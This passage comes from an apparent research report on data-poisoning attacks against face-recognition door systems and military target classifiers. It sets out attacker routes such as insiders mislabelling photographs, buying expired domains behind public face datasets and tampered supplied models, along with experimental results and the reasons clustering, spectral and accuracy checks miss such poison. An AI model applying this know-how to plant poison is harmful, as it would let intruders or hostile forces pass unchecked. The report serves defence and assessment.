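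Finally, the attack succeeds only if nobody acts on information that contradicts the classifier. DARPA, the US military's research agency, plans to test a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. A would-be participant asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the test team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors.

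A second sensor helps less if its model learned from the same labels. Suppose the army films each vehicle with a colour and a thermal camera at once, and one person labels both recordings. A single false label then poisons both models, and both will classify the new vehicle as friendly. A map of where friendly units are does not depend on those labels, so it could still show that no friendly vehicle should be there.

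### Tests on radar images

The closest recent experiment on military vehicles used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes. An attacker can hide a trigger in speckle, the grainy pattern that covers these pictures. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, and on a collection covering six types of ship.

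Ten simulated participants trained a shared model by federated learning. The malicious ones blended a small bright spot into some of their images so that it was hard to see, and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The table gives the results for MSTAR. "Plain averaging" is the standard way of combining the participants' changes to the model, with no defence.

| Malicious participants | Attack success, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Attack success with the study's defence |
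|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 85.2% | 92.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 10 | 95.6% | 88.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 98.6% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

One bad participant in ten was enough for a high success rate. Adding two more raised it further but lowered accuracy on clean data by 9 points, which a careful operator might notice. The attacker also did not need to keep poisoning the training. In a related test on MSTAR, poisoning in a single round succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent for poisoning in every round.

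Hou and colleagues designed their defence against hidden triggers. It looks for unusual frequency patterns in participants' changes to the model, trains the model on simulated speckle and gives less weight to participants whose changes are erratic. Genuine radar images with the wrong labels would contain no trigger, but the participants who supplied them might still stand out because of their changes to the model.

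Every vehicle type was on the declared list, and the error occurred only when the trigger was present, so this was not a latent class attack. The researchers added the trigger to the images digitally, whereas a real attacker would have to make the vehicle itself produce the right echo.

Researchers could easily test this directly by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Yang, Miller and Kesidis on MSTAR, with one vehicle type as the latent class. MSTAR also lends some support to the invented example, because it shows that a few hundred images can be enough for a model to learn a vehicle, at least in a benchmark of this kind. Without an attack, the shared model correctly identified about 95 per cent of test images after training on only 233 to 299 images of each vehicle type.

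The closest test without a trigger taught a model to classify Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks, but the test used ordinary colour photographs and had no friendly or hostile classes.

### Malicious software and network traffic

A security program that sorts files into harmless and malicious also separates friends from foes. Here, a family of malicious programs that nobody has catalogued corresponds to the new vehicle.

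Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, studied attackers who cannot change any labels. The attacker adds an unusual combination of features to harmless programs and releases them where a security company will collect them. The company correctly labels them harmless, and its detector learns to associate the combination with harmless files. The attacker then builds the same combination into a malicious program so that the detector will classify it as harmless. In one set of tests, the attacker poisoned 6,000 programs, or 1 per cent of the training data, and could control only 17 features of each file.

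Severi also designed triggers for classifiers that detect malicious network traffic, such as hijacked computers communicating with their controller. The classifier receives summaries of the connections made in each 30-second window, so the attacker has to create a pattern that still shows up in the summaries. Both attacks need a trigger, so the detector should still catch malicious files and traffic that lack it.

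Another of Severi's attacks works without a trigger or false labels. In federated learning, an attacker who controls part of the network can block updates from participants who hold examples of one class, so the shared model hardly learns it. In a test on DBPedia, a collection of texts drawn from Wikipedia, 15 participants held examples of the chosen class. An attacker who knew which participants these were cut the model's accuracy on that class to 6 per cent by blocking five of them, and to zero by blocking ten. An attacker could use this method to keep correct examples of a foe out of a model's training, which might make a few mislabelled ones more effective. Severi also tested blocking together with poisoning, but on DBPedia and on pictures of handwriting and clothing, not on malicious software or network traffic.

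A latent class might be easier to plant in software than in pictures. A person can tell a tank from a lorry, but Severi points out that checking executable files takes expert analysts. If a developer takes labels from existing scanners, a new malicious family that none of them detects could enter the training data as "harmless" without anyone tampering with a label. The attacker would only have to spread enough copies before the scanners could detect the family. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Severi's poisoning attacks on malware detectors all use triggers.

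### Sparing a foe and striking a friend

Kwik distinguishes two ways an attacker can turn a recognition system against its owner. The attacker can make the system overlook the attacker's forces, which Kwik calls a false negative, or make it fire on the owner's forces, which Kwik calls a "military false positive". The two errors have different consequences, so a system should not use the same threshold to guard against both.

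Let *h* be the probability that an object is hostile, *F* the cost of acting against an object that is not, and *S* the cost of sparing one that is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *h*)*F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *hS*. Acting is the better choice when

*h* > *F* / (*F* + *S*)

*F* is very large for a weapon. If striking a friend or a civilian is 19 times worse than sparing a foe, the weapon should fire only when *h* is above 0.95. If an alarm just prompts a soldier to look, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If missing a foe is 19 times worse than that, the alarm should sound whenever *h* is above 0.05.

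In the example, the clean model gave the new vehicle a hostile share of 0.70. Treated as a probability, that would set off the alarm but not a weapon with a cautious threshold, so the weapon would have spared the vehicle even without the poison. The poison does its harm by lowering the hostile share to 0.02, which keeps the alarm from going off, so nobody checks the vehicle. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.01 would catch this vehicle but might flood the soldier with false alarms, and a more confident poisoned model could produce a share below that threshold too. The formula relies on *h* being accurate, which the poison is designed to prevent.

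An attacker could also use a latent class attack to cause the opposite error, by labelling images of the army's own new vehicle "hostile". This looks harder because the army knows what it is about to field and can put the vehicle in its test set, and because the poison has to push the hostile share above 0.95. An attacker who only wants to be spared can succeed with any label other than "hostile".

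### What military and legal writers say

The Modern War Institute at West Point compares poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings. Both aim to deceive an enemy, but a poisoned classifier would repeat its error in every copy of the system until someone retrained it.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that poisoned target recognition could miss enemy forces or cause troops to fire on their own side. He considers satellites especially exposed because their reports are hard to check on the ground, and a poisoned classifier might run for months unnoticed. He supports the warning more with reasoning than with cases, and the four cases he features are a chatbot, the online sources Wikipedia and LAION, a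 Russian-linked propaganda network and a study of drug doses. He also illustrates hidden poison with an experiment in which a sticker made a model misread a stop sign, but the work he cites fooled models that had not been poisoned.

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data, for example to make their drones misidentify American vehicles. He expects a recruited engineer inside the adversary's programme to be the most effective route and the riskiest. He says only that poisoning may make misidentification more likely, and he warns that US target recognition faces the same threat.

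The law of war does little to restrict the act of poisoning itself. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White points out that poisoning happens mostly before a conflict, when that law does not yet apply. Kwik thinks that even during a war, poisoning is less likely than a trigger attack to count legally as an "attack", because the poisoner can seldom foresee when and where the system will be used. Poisoning that makes a weapon spare someone is even harder to classify as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent.

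The label could matter in law, however. Poisoning a weapon so that it mistakes soldiers for civilians or Red Cross staff might amount to perfidy, which is the forbidden act of feigning protected status. Kwik leans against calling it perfidy when no human is involved, arguing that a machine cannot be deceived. He sees a better case if a human operator calls off a strike because of the false label. "Friendly" is not a protected status of this kind, so an attacker who chose that label would probably avoid the question of perfidy.

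Kwik argues that the army using the system must still keep checking whether its systems are reliable, though only for faults that it could foresee and identify. Kwik also argues that releasing a badly poisoned weapon could make the army responsible for an indiscriminate attack. It is less clear who counts as the attacker when one side interferes with the other's weapon. William Boothby, a former senior Royal Air Force lawyer, still treated this as an open question in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026).

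### Public tests and real cases

DARPA's SABER is the best-known public test programme. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft as an enemy would, choosing systems that could enter service within one to three years. Poisoning is one of the threats that motivate it. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. The programme's manager says there is no well-developed way to test systems already in use. BAE Systems won one of the contracts, worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). These public descriptions give no results for a poisoned target recogniser.

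There is no publicly known, confirmed case of poisoned data making a military system classify an enemy as a friend. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the attacker would want to keep using the method and the victim would not want to reveal the weakness.

Armies can mistake an enemy for a friend without any data poisoning, for example when an enemy aircraft arrives at the time a friendly one is due. In January 2024 a drone killed US troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base.

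An investigator could hardly tell from a single incident whether poisoning was the cause, because a clean model can also classify an unfamiliar vehicle as friendly, especially in a poor image. Poisoning would be more plausible if the model confidently classified one new type of enemy vehicle as friendly from many angles but gave low confidence scores to other unfamiliar vehicles. An honest labelling mistake could produce the same pattern, so the investigator would need to find the mislabelled images, retrain the model without them to see whether the error disappeared, and then trace who had supplied them. Kwik notes that the army operating the system is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong, and urges it to keep proper records.

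## Who could plant the poison, and when would it be worth the trouble?

To attack Anna's door by poisoning, someone has to reach the training data, the enrolment record or the model. Most published experiments start with an attacker who already has this access. An operator also needs to know who could get it, and whether they would bother when a stolen badge or a printed photograph might be enough.

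### What the attacker has to know and control

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that many studies give the attacker unrealistic powers, often without stating them. They propose describing an attacker by four things, whose initials spell FAIL: the input features the attacker knows, their knowledge of the learning algorithm, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change.

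By this measure a latent class attack requires little of the attacker. If Boris wants a closed-set classifier to learn his face as Anna's, he doesn't need to alter his photographs or know which features the network uses, how the developer trains it or what the other folders contain. But he does need a false label, and Suciu and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker cannot choose labels. For example, someone who writes malicious software can get a sample into a security company's collection, but the company's engineers decide how to label it. For this reason, Suciu and colleagues considered but rejected as impractical an attack close to what Boris would do, in which the target is added to the training data under the attacker's label.

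Their objection holds if Boris just sends in his photograph, since nobody would have reason to file it under "Anna". It does not hold if an insider does the filing, or for collections where the name is fixed first and the picture is fetched later. An operator should therefore ask who attaches names to pictures, and whether anyone can change a picture afterwards.

Outsiders seldom have direct access to training data, judging by a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, report that 71.6 per cent said third parties could not reach their training data, while 6.6 per cent said it was public. Indirect access is more common. An attacker who controlled enough public sources could alter 5 per cent of the training data for 40.6 per cent of the respondents' models. Nearly half (48.1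 per cent) of respondents fine-tuned models from elsewhere. The survey's figures cover many industries, so those for access control may differ, and they leave out what employees can reach.

### Five routes to the door

| Who plants the poison | Access needed | What it corrupts | How long the fault lasts | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider who labels staff photographs | Permission to add or rename training files | Labels, and through them the weights | Until the developer retrains on correct labels | Misfiled pictures and perhaps a log of who filed them |
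| Someone who controls the connection during enrolment | The network between the camera and the server | The enrolment record | Until the person enrols again | The swapped pictures, if the system keeps them |
| A contributor to federated training | A device that takes part in the training | The shared weights | Fades with honest training, sometimes slowly | Unusual changes to the model, if the server stores them |
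| A publisher of scraped pictures | A web address on the collection's list | Pictures under fixed names, and through them the weights | As long as anyone uses a model trained on that download | The downloaded files and the domain's ownership record |
| A supplier of a pretrained model | A customer who installs the model | The weights | Until the customer replaces the model | The model file |

The insider has the easiest job, since he only has to put pictures in the wrong folder. If he leaves the pictures of Boris in Anna's folder, an auditor may find these clear portraits of the intruder. If he deletes them once the model is trained, the fault will probably disappear when the developer next trains the classifier from scratch. At a site with a closed-set classifier, that retraining could happen as soon as somebody joins or leaves.

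To swap Anna's pictures over the network, an attacker must have access to it when she enrols or updates them. Cole and colleagues, who tested such a swap, cite a 2020 security review of 127 popular home routers that found flaws an attacker could use to carry it out. This attack therefore suits accounts that people open from home. At an office where the reader takes the pictures, the attacker would have to get into the office network or the reader.

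The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US agencies wrote with Australian, New Zealand and British partners, lists federated training among ways to protect privacy. The photographs stay on the participants' devices, so the operator cannot see mislabelled ones. An attacker can use this route only if the supplier trains this way, and honest participants may gradually undo the damage.

A supplier can edit the model's weights directly instead of poisoning the data, as in the merged-classes attack. *FIDA* (2026) describes another way to alter a supplied face model. The customer's own labelled data stays clean, so a search of the customer's files would find no poison. The attack was tested on tasks such as recognising emotions and estimating age, but not on recognising identity. A tampered model can also spread because other developers may build on it, as the NSA guidance warns.

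### Buying the address behind a photograph

An outsider can make a label false without editing it, by replacing the picture it describes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many public collections are only lists of web addresses, each with a name or caption. Copyright, privacy or storage costs keep the maintainers from distributing the pictures, so each developer downloads them from the original websites. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different pictures under the same entry.

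Three of the collections they examined contain faces, mostly of celebrities. In 2022 they checked how many of the pictures were hosted on expired domains, and how many of those an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

| Collection | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Roughly how many pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | 4,400 |
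| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | 190 |

Carlini and colleagues monitored domains they had bought and found that people were still downloading these old lists, at least three times a month for VGG Face and at least seven for FaceScrub. FaceScrub and PubFig came with cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a file changes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. VGG Face had none. A developer who downloaded a collection before the attacker bought the domains would have a clean copy.

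The attacker cannot edit the names but doesn't need to, because putting Boris's photograph at an address listed under an actor's name produces the kind of false example that a latent class attack uses. Choosing the target is harder. Anna is unlikely to be on a list of celebrities, so the attacker would need a listed person whose embedding is close to hers and whose pictures are on domains for sale. The 4,400 pictures in VGG Face are probably spread across many people, with only a few under any one name.

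Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, by replacing 1,000 of them in their own copy. The resulting model gave one chosen picture the wrong label 60 per cent of the time, so poisoning a tiny share of a huge collection can matter. But they did not try to make a face model confuse two people. Like the five-copy experiment of 2017, their test concerned a particular picture rather than a person who might appear in different lighting.

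No later measurement of the face collections seems to be available. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether text planted in public comment sections would survive into the training data of language models, which is a different route into different data. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count of roughly 65,000 re-registrations of lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations, but the abuse it describes is the spread of malicious software, not the poisoning of datasets.

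### Simpler ways in

Someone who wants to get past Anna's door once has easier options than data poisoning. In *All Access*, the security company Trend Micro reports that it tested four face recognition devices for doors and got past their security measures with a mixture of digital and physical attacks. The first method listed in the company's *No Entry* is showing the camera a still picture.

| Method | Whom the log names | What may give it away |
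|---|---|---|
| Adding Boris as a user | The new account | An account that matches nobody on the payroll |
| Stealing Anna's card | Anna | Anna misses the card, and a face check stops Boris |
| Showing a mask or a replayed video | Anna | A check for fake faces, or anyone watching the door |
| Enrolling a blended photograph | The person who enrolled | The picture on file |
| Poisoning | Anna | Misfiled pictures, a faulty model, or visits when Anna was elsewhere |

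Blended photographs, or morphs, come closest to poisoning. Suppose software merges pictures of Anna and Boris into one face that resembles both, and Anna, who is in on the plan, submits the blend with her passport application. If the official accepts it as a picture of her, she receives a genuine passport. Boris can also travel on it, because a border gate compares his live face with the blend.

A blend works much like an evenly shared enrolment record, though its embedding may not land midway between the two people's, because averaging the pixels of two pictures is not the same as averaging their embeddings. A blend also fits two people into a single picture, so it could work on a system that stores only one, where swapping whole samples would lock Anna out. But it fails if the passport office takes the photograph itself, and it normally requires Anna's cooperation, whereas a poisoner can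 use her identity without her knowledge.

### When poison has the advantage

An insider who can edit training folders may also be able to create accounts, and would then have little reason to poison the data except to avoid detection. Creating an account for Boris takes minutes and works at once, but Anna's office would then have 201 accounts for 200 employees, and a routine comparison with the payroll would expose him. Poisoning adds no account, and it also suits someone with narrower access, such as a contractor who labels photographs but has no rights in the access control system.

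A stolen card would also put Anna's name in the log. The advantage of poisoning is that Anna still has her card, her own face still opens the door, and Boris carries nothing that a guard could find. The attacker has to keep Anna's access working normally, because a user whose access gets worse may become suspicious. *Biometric Backdoors* lists this among the obstacles to poisoning a record that updates itself. Boris can still be caught if the log shows Anna entering while she is on holiday, or if the system keeps a picture of every visitor.

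Preparation is where poison compares badly. The attacker may wait months for the next training run and cannot be sure that it worked until Boris tries the door. A simple model shows how this trades off against the lower risk on each visit. Let *s* be the chance that the preparation works and *q* the chance that a visit leads to discovery, which ends the attack. Over *n* planned visits, the expected number that go undiscovered is

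*s* × [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mask always fools the reader but carries a 20 per cent risk of discovery on each visit, while poison has only a 10 per cent chance of working and then a 1 per cent risk per visit. For a single visit, an intruder can expect 0.8 undiscovered visits with the mask and 0.1 with the poison. Over 52 planned visits, or one a week for a year, both methods give about four. Beyond that, the mask adds almost nothing, while the poison's total keeps rising towards 9.9.

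A thief who wants one laptop would use the mask. Poison makes more sense for a patient attacker, such as a spy who wants to read documents in the same room for years, but only if the operator watches its accounts and doors closely enough to make simpler methods risky. A better check for fake faces would give such an attacker more reason to use poison, because such a check cannot stop it.

### Has it ever happened?

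We have found no documented case in which data poisoning let anyone through a door, a gate or a login. A full search of the incident databases might find one, but they are poorly suited to this. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents, with entry counts updated to July 2026, and observes that few cover AI security and most rely on press articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. A successful poisoning would be especially easy to miss, because the log would record the intruder's entry as an ordinary visit by Anna.

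The closest thing to a real case comes from an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Two respondents described poisoning, one in almost no detail. The other said that a partner company's labelling staff felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". This supports the idea that people who label data sometimes corrupt it on purpose, but these workers wanted the model to fail and were not trying to get anyone admitted.

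Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched two general picture collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They do not report searching the face collections this way. NCC Group's *Machine Learning 102* (2023) describes an attack on a model that compares the face in a badge photograph with a live picture, but the security company built the model itself for the demonstration.

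Attackers seem to prefer simpler methods than poisoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of how to report security incidents involving AI, notes that the research literature on attacks is large but the record of real incidents is small. It cites evidence that attackers mostly rely on phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. A compromised supplier could also deliver a tampered face model, so a preference for familiar methods doesn't rule out that kind of attack. But much simpler attacks have defeated face locks. The AI Incident Database's *Facial-Recognition Smart Lockers Hacked by Fourth-Graders* records a 2019 case in which schoolchildren defeated the locks of a company that claimed to run the world's largest network of delivery lockers.

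## Would ordinary checks of the data and of the system's accuracy reveal the poison?

The accuracy tests an operator normally runs before relying on a recognition system would almost certainly miss a latent class, because they measure averages and the intruder is one person. A careful developer also cleans the training data before using it, and inspecting that data is more promising because it contains the false pictures. But the usual methods depend on how much poison there is, and large face collections contain so many accidental errors that a deliberate one is hard to recognise.

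### What an acceptance test measures

Clean accuracy and the false match rate usually decide whether a system passes an acceptance test. The test for clean accuracy doesn't include Boris, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, poisoning caused only about 45 extra errors in 9,000 test images. An operator without a clean copy of the model has no baseline to compare the poisoned model's accuracy with.

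The false match rate could in principle include Boris, since it measures how often people who should not match do. If someone compared a million outsiders with the 200 records at Anna's office, that would make 200 million pairs, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 20,000 of them would match by chance. If the poison makes Boris match Anna every time, the total rises by one, and the rate changes in the ninth decimal place.

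A real test would be much smaller. If the tester draws 10,000 impostors at random from the million, the chance that Boris is among them is

10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 per cent

The tester would need 500,000 people for an even chance of including Boris. Even if he were among the 10,000 impostors, the test would produce about 200 chance matches against the office's records, and his would be one more on the list. The true chance that the 10,000 include him is probably below 1 per cent, because testers use volunteers or research collections and Boris can stay out of both.

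### The rule of three

A test that finds no errors at all looks more reassuring. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a system errs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no errors in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 faultless trials the bound is 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 faultless trials.

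The bound applies to the average over the population the tester sampled. In a population of a million, an average of 3 in 10,000 could mean that the system accepts 300 people every time, and Boris could be one of them. To lower the bound to one person in a million, the tester would need three million trials.

Comparisons in real trials also overlap, because each person takes part in many of them, so one unusual face can cause many errors. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured this effect in IJB-C, a standard test collection of 3,531 people. Its official test makes 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but at a false match rate of one in a million, these provided only as much information as about 2.7 million independent comparisons. That would yield two or three independent false matches, while common rules require at least 10 or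 30. Developers nevertheless publish results at that rate. A trial among Anna's colleagues would be weaker still, since 200 people make only 19,900 pairs, with about two false matches expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Dai and colleagues also found a much larger distortion, unrelated to poison. Many people in test collections also appear in the training data, and a model keeps people it trained on unusually far apart. At a false match rate of one in a million, one model wrongly rejected 1.38 per cent of genuine pairs. When the researchers removed the people it had probably trained on from the test, the rate rose to 19.14 per cent. The threshold needed for the same false match rate rose from 0.34 to 0.53. An operator who used the lower threshold from the first test would admit more strangers than the data sheet stated. Errors of this size would hide any small loss of accuracy from the poison.

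### Testing the likely intruders

The numbers are much more favorable if the operator can name the people who might benefit from the poison. At Anna's office, these might be the staff who handle training data, the contractors who label photographs, and former employees with a grievance. Suppose the list has 40 names. The operator takes 30 new photographs of each person and compares them with all 200 records.

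This makes 240,000 comparisons, so about 24 chance matches are likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000. They should be scattered over the 8,000 pairs of suspect and record, whereas a poisoned pair would match in many of its 30 photographs. A close resemblance would also produce repeated matches. To tell poisoning from resemblance, the operator could run the same photographs through another supplier's model, which should also match real lookalikes but is unlikely to contain the same poison. Data staff may have records of their own, so the test has to look for matches between their photographs and other people's records.

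The rule of three now applies to the individual, because every trial concerns that person. If none of Boris's 30 photographs matches, his acceptance rate is probably below about 10 per cent. That may not be low enough, because at 10 per cent he would have a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. A hundred photographs without a match would lower the bound to 3 per cent. The photographs must come from many different occasions, because near copies add little.

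A clean result would show that the system, with its present model and records, rarely accepts this person under the conditions tested. The operator would have to repeat the test after each change to the model or records. The test's main weakness is that it covers only people on the list, and a corrupt contractor may plant the poison for a friend whose name the operator has never heard.

An army has a shorter list, since there are far fewer types of armoured vehicle than people. It can test its classifier on pictures of every known hostile type, but this helps against a latent class attack only if intelligence staff add new vehicles to the test set as soon as they have usable pictures, for example from a parade.

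### Splitting a folder in two

Anyone with access to the training data can look for the false pictures themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe a method that needs no trusted data. The defender trains a model on the suspect collection, runs every training picture through it, and saves the features from its last hidden layer. The defender then takes one class at a time, compresses each picture's features to about ten numbers, and uses k-means to sort the pictures into two groups. (K-means picks two centres, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until little changes.)

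K-means always returns two groups, even from a clean folder, so the defender must decide whether either one is poison. The study tried three tests:

| Test | Sign of poison | Clean classes | Problem with a latent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | One group is much smaller | Between 50/50 and 70/30 | Poison that fills half the folder looks normal |
| Silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the groups separate | A high score, from about 0.10 to 0.15 | At most 0.11 | Anna with and without glasses may also form two groups |
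| Reclassification | A model retrained without the group gives it another label | Most pictures keep their label | The new model may find that the intruder resembles the target |

On handwritten digits with a trigger, the groups separated clean from poisoned pictures almost perfectly. The researchers found reclassification the most reliable way to judge the groups.

Reclassification also seems best suited to a latent class. If the defender removes Boris's pictures from Anna's folder and retrains, the new model is no longer trained to label him Anna. If k-means separates the groups perfectly, the test fails only when the target is the class that a clean model would most often choose for the intruder, as in 10 of the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs. However, the test may also flag the genuine pictures. If the defender removes those instead, the new model learns the label "Anna" only from Boris's pictures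 and may not recognise her. Somebody who knows Anna therefore has to look at both groups, and the 2018 study suggests showing each as a mosaic of small pictures.

It is less certain that the groups would separate at all. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues think their method works because the model has learned to distinguish the poison's true class from the target class. Nobody trains the model to distinguish Boris from Anna. When the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the three digits lay much closer to one another than to the poison. But the CIFAR-10 network trained on arbitrary pairs of classes kept the classes in each pair apart. Two faces under one name might fall somewhere between these cases.

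A high silhouette score can also be a false alarm. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports many sets of clean images that scored higher than sets containing backdoor images. Similarly, *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* notes that a cluster does not prove that a hidden class exists.

### Looking along the widest direction

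Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the same kind of division differently. They also train on the suspect data and collect the features of all pictures with one label. They subtract the average and find the direction in which the features vary most, then score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned pictures they expect, and retrain.

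A little algebra shows when this works. Let ε be the share of Boris's pictures in the folder, and *d* the distance between the average features of the two people. Along the line joining them, the mixture adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance. A typical picture of Anna lies ε*d* from the folder's average and a typical picture of Boris (1 − ε)*d*. Ignoring the ordinary variation between photographs, this gives:

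| Boris's share of the folder | Added variance, as a fraction of *d*² | His score compared with Anna's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 9,801 times as high |
| 10% | 0.09 | 81 times |
| One third | 0.22 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | Equal |

If Boris's pictures made up 1 per cent of the folder, they would stand out along the direction that separates them from Anna's, but they would add so little variance that the widest direction may reflect something else, such as lighting. If they made up half the folder, as in the 2026 experiments, they would dominate the widest direction but score no higher than Anna's, so the method would discard both alike. A plot of positions along that direction might still show two separate clusters.

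Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if ε is below one half and

*d*² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At a 10 per cent share, the groups must lie 7.7σ apart, and at 1 per cent 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances.

Their CIFAR-10 tests used triggers. When the researchers added 500 false images to a class of 5,000, the method left at most seven behind. When they added 250, it left as many as 57 in one case. The method also removed every false image when they combined cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added triggered pictures of cars under that label. That is encouraging for Anna's folder, since her appearance presumably varies less than cats differ from dogs.

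### Small or similar groups

The pictures in a latent class form a natural group, which gives the defender one advantage. Boris's photographs share a face, whereas pictures that carry a subtle trigger may have little in common. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of CIFAR-10 images with a single altered pixel, which clustering separates poorly.

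That advantage shrinks when the group is small or resembles the target. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), both clustering and spectral signatures failed to separate the poison at a rate of 0.4 per cent. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poison designed to lie close to the target class. The researchers specified which class to search. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the method removed 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those removed were poisoned. Boris does not design his photographs this way, but a brother of the target might present the same difficulty.

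In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues ran the closest test without a trigger, making classifiers fail on one natural subgroup of a known class. With 126 false examples, a CIFAR-10 model misclassified 74 per cent of the chosen subgroup, and 29 raised the error by 50 per cent for one group in a face dataset. They report that clustering and spectral signatures had limitations against the attack. They also prove that, under some assumptions, models that judge each input only by nearby examples cannot resist it. The same reasoning seems to apply to Boris, because there are no correctly labelled examples near his face.

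A popular check on labels can also miss the poison. In *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grade a collection partly by finding each picture's ten nearest neighbours and counting how many have the same label. They tested the grade on labels switched at random, which leave a mislabelled picture surrounded by correctly labelled ones. But if Anna's folder holds 11 or more similar pictures of Boris, the ten nearest neighbours of each may also be pictures of Boris labelled "Anna", and the check would then find no mismatch among them.

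For faces, it would be safer to compare the pictures in a folder directly with one another, as DEFEAT and Guardian do for enrolment records, using a face model that was not trained on the suspect collection. Dai and colleagues require a separate model of this kind when they search for people who appear in more than one collection. Suppose Anna's folder contains 15 pictures of her and five of Boris. Of the 190 possible pairs, 75 would show two different people, and most of those should have low similarity. Even a single false picture would match poorly with the other 19. This check uses the label, which the failed outlier test of 2017 ignored. It would still be less reliable for lookalikes and very poor photographs.

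### Searching for classes that nobody declared

Other researchers start by suspecting that the list of classes is incomplete. *Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, 2024) develops a method that first appeared in a 2020 draft and a 2021 conference paper with the same title. In the conference paper, Zhao, Zhang and Zhou imagine a clinic that has no CT scanner and records its lung cancer patients as having asthma or pneumonia. They also mention a new type of aircraft that analysts have mislabelled as older types, an example close to the military case.

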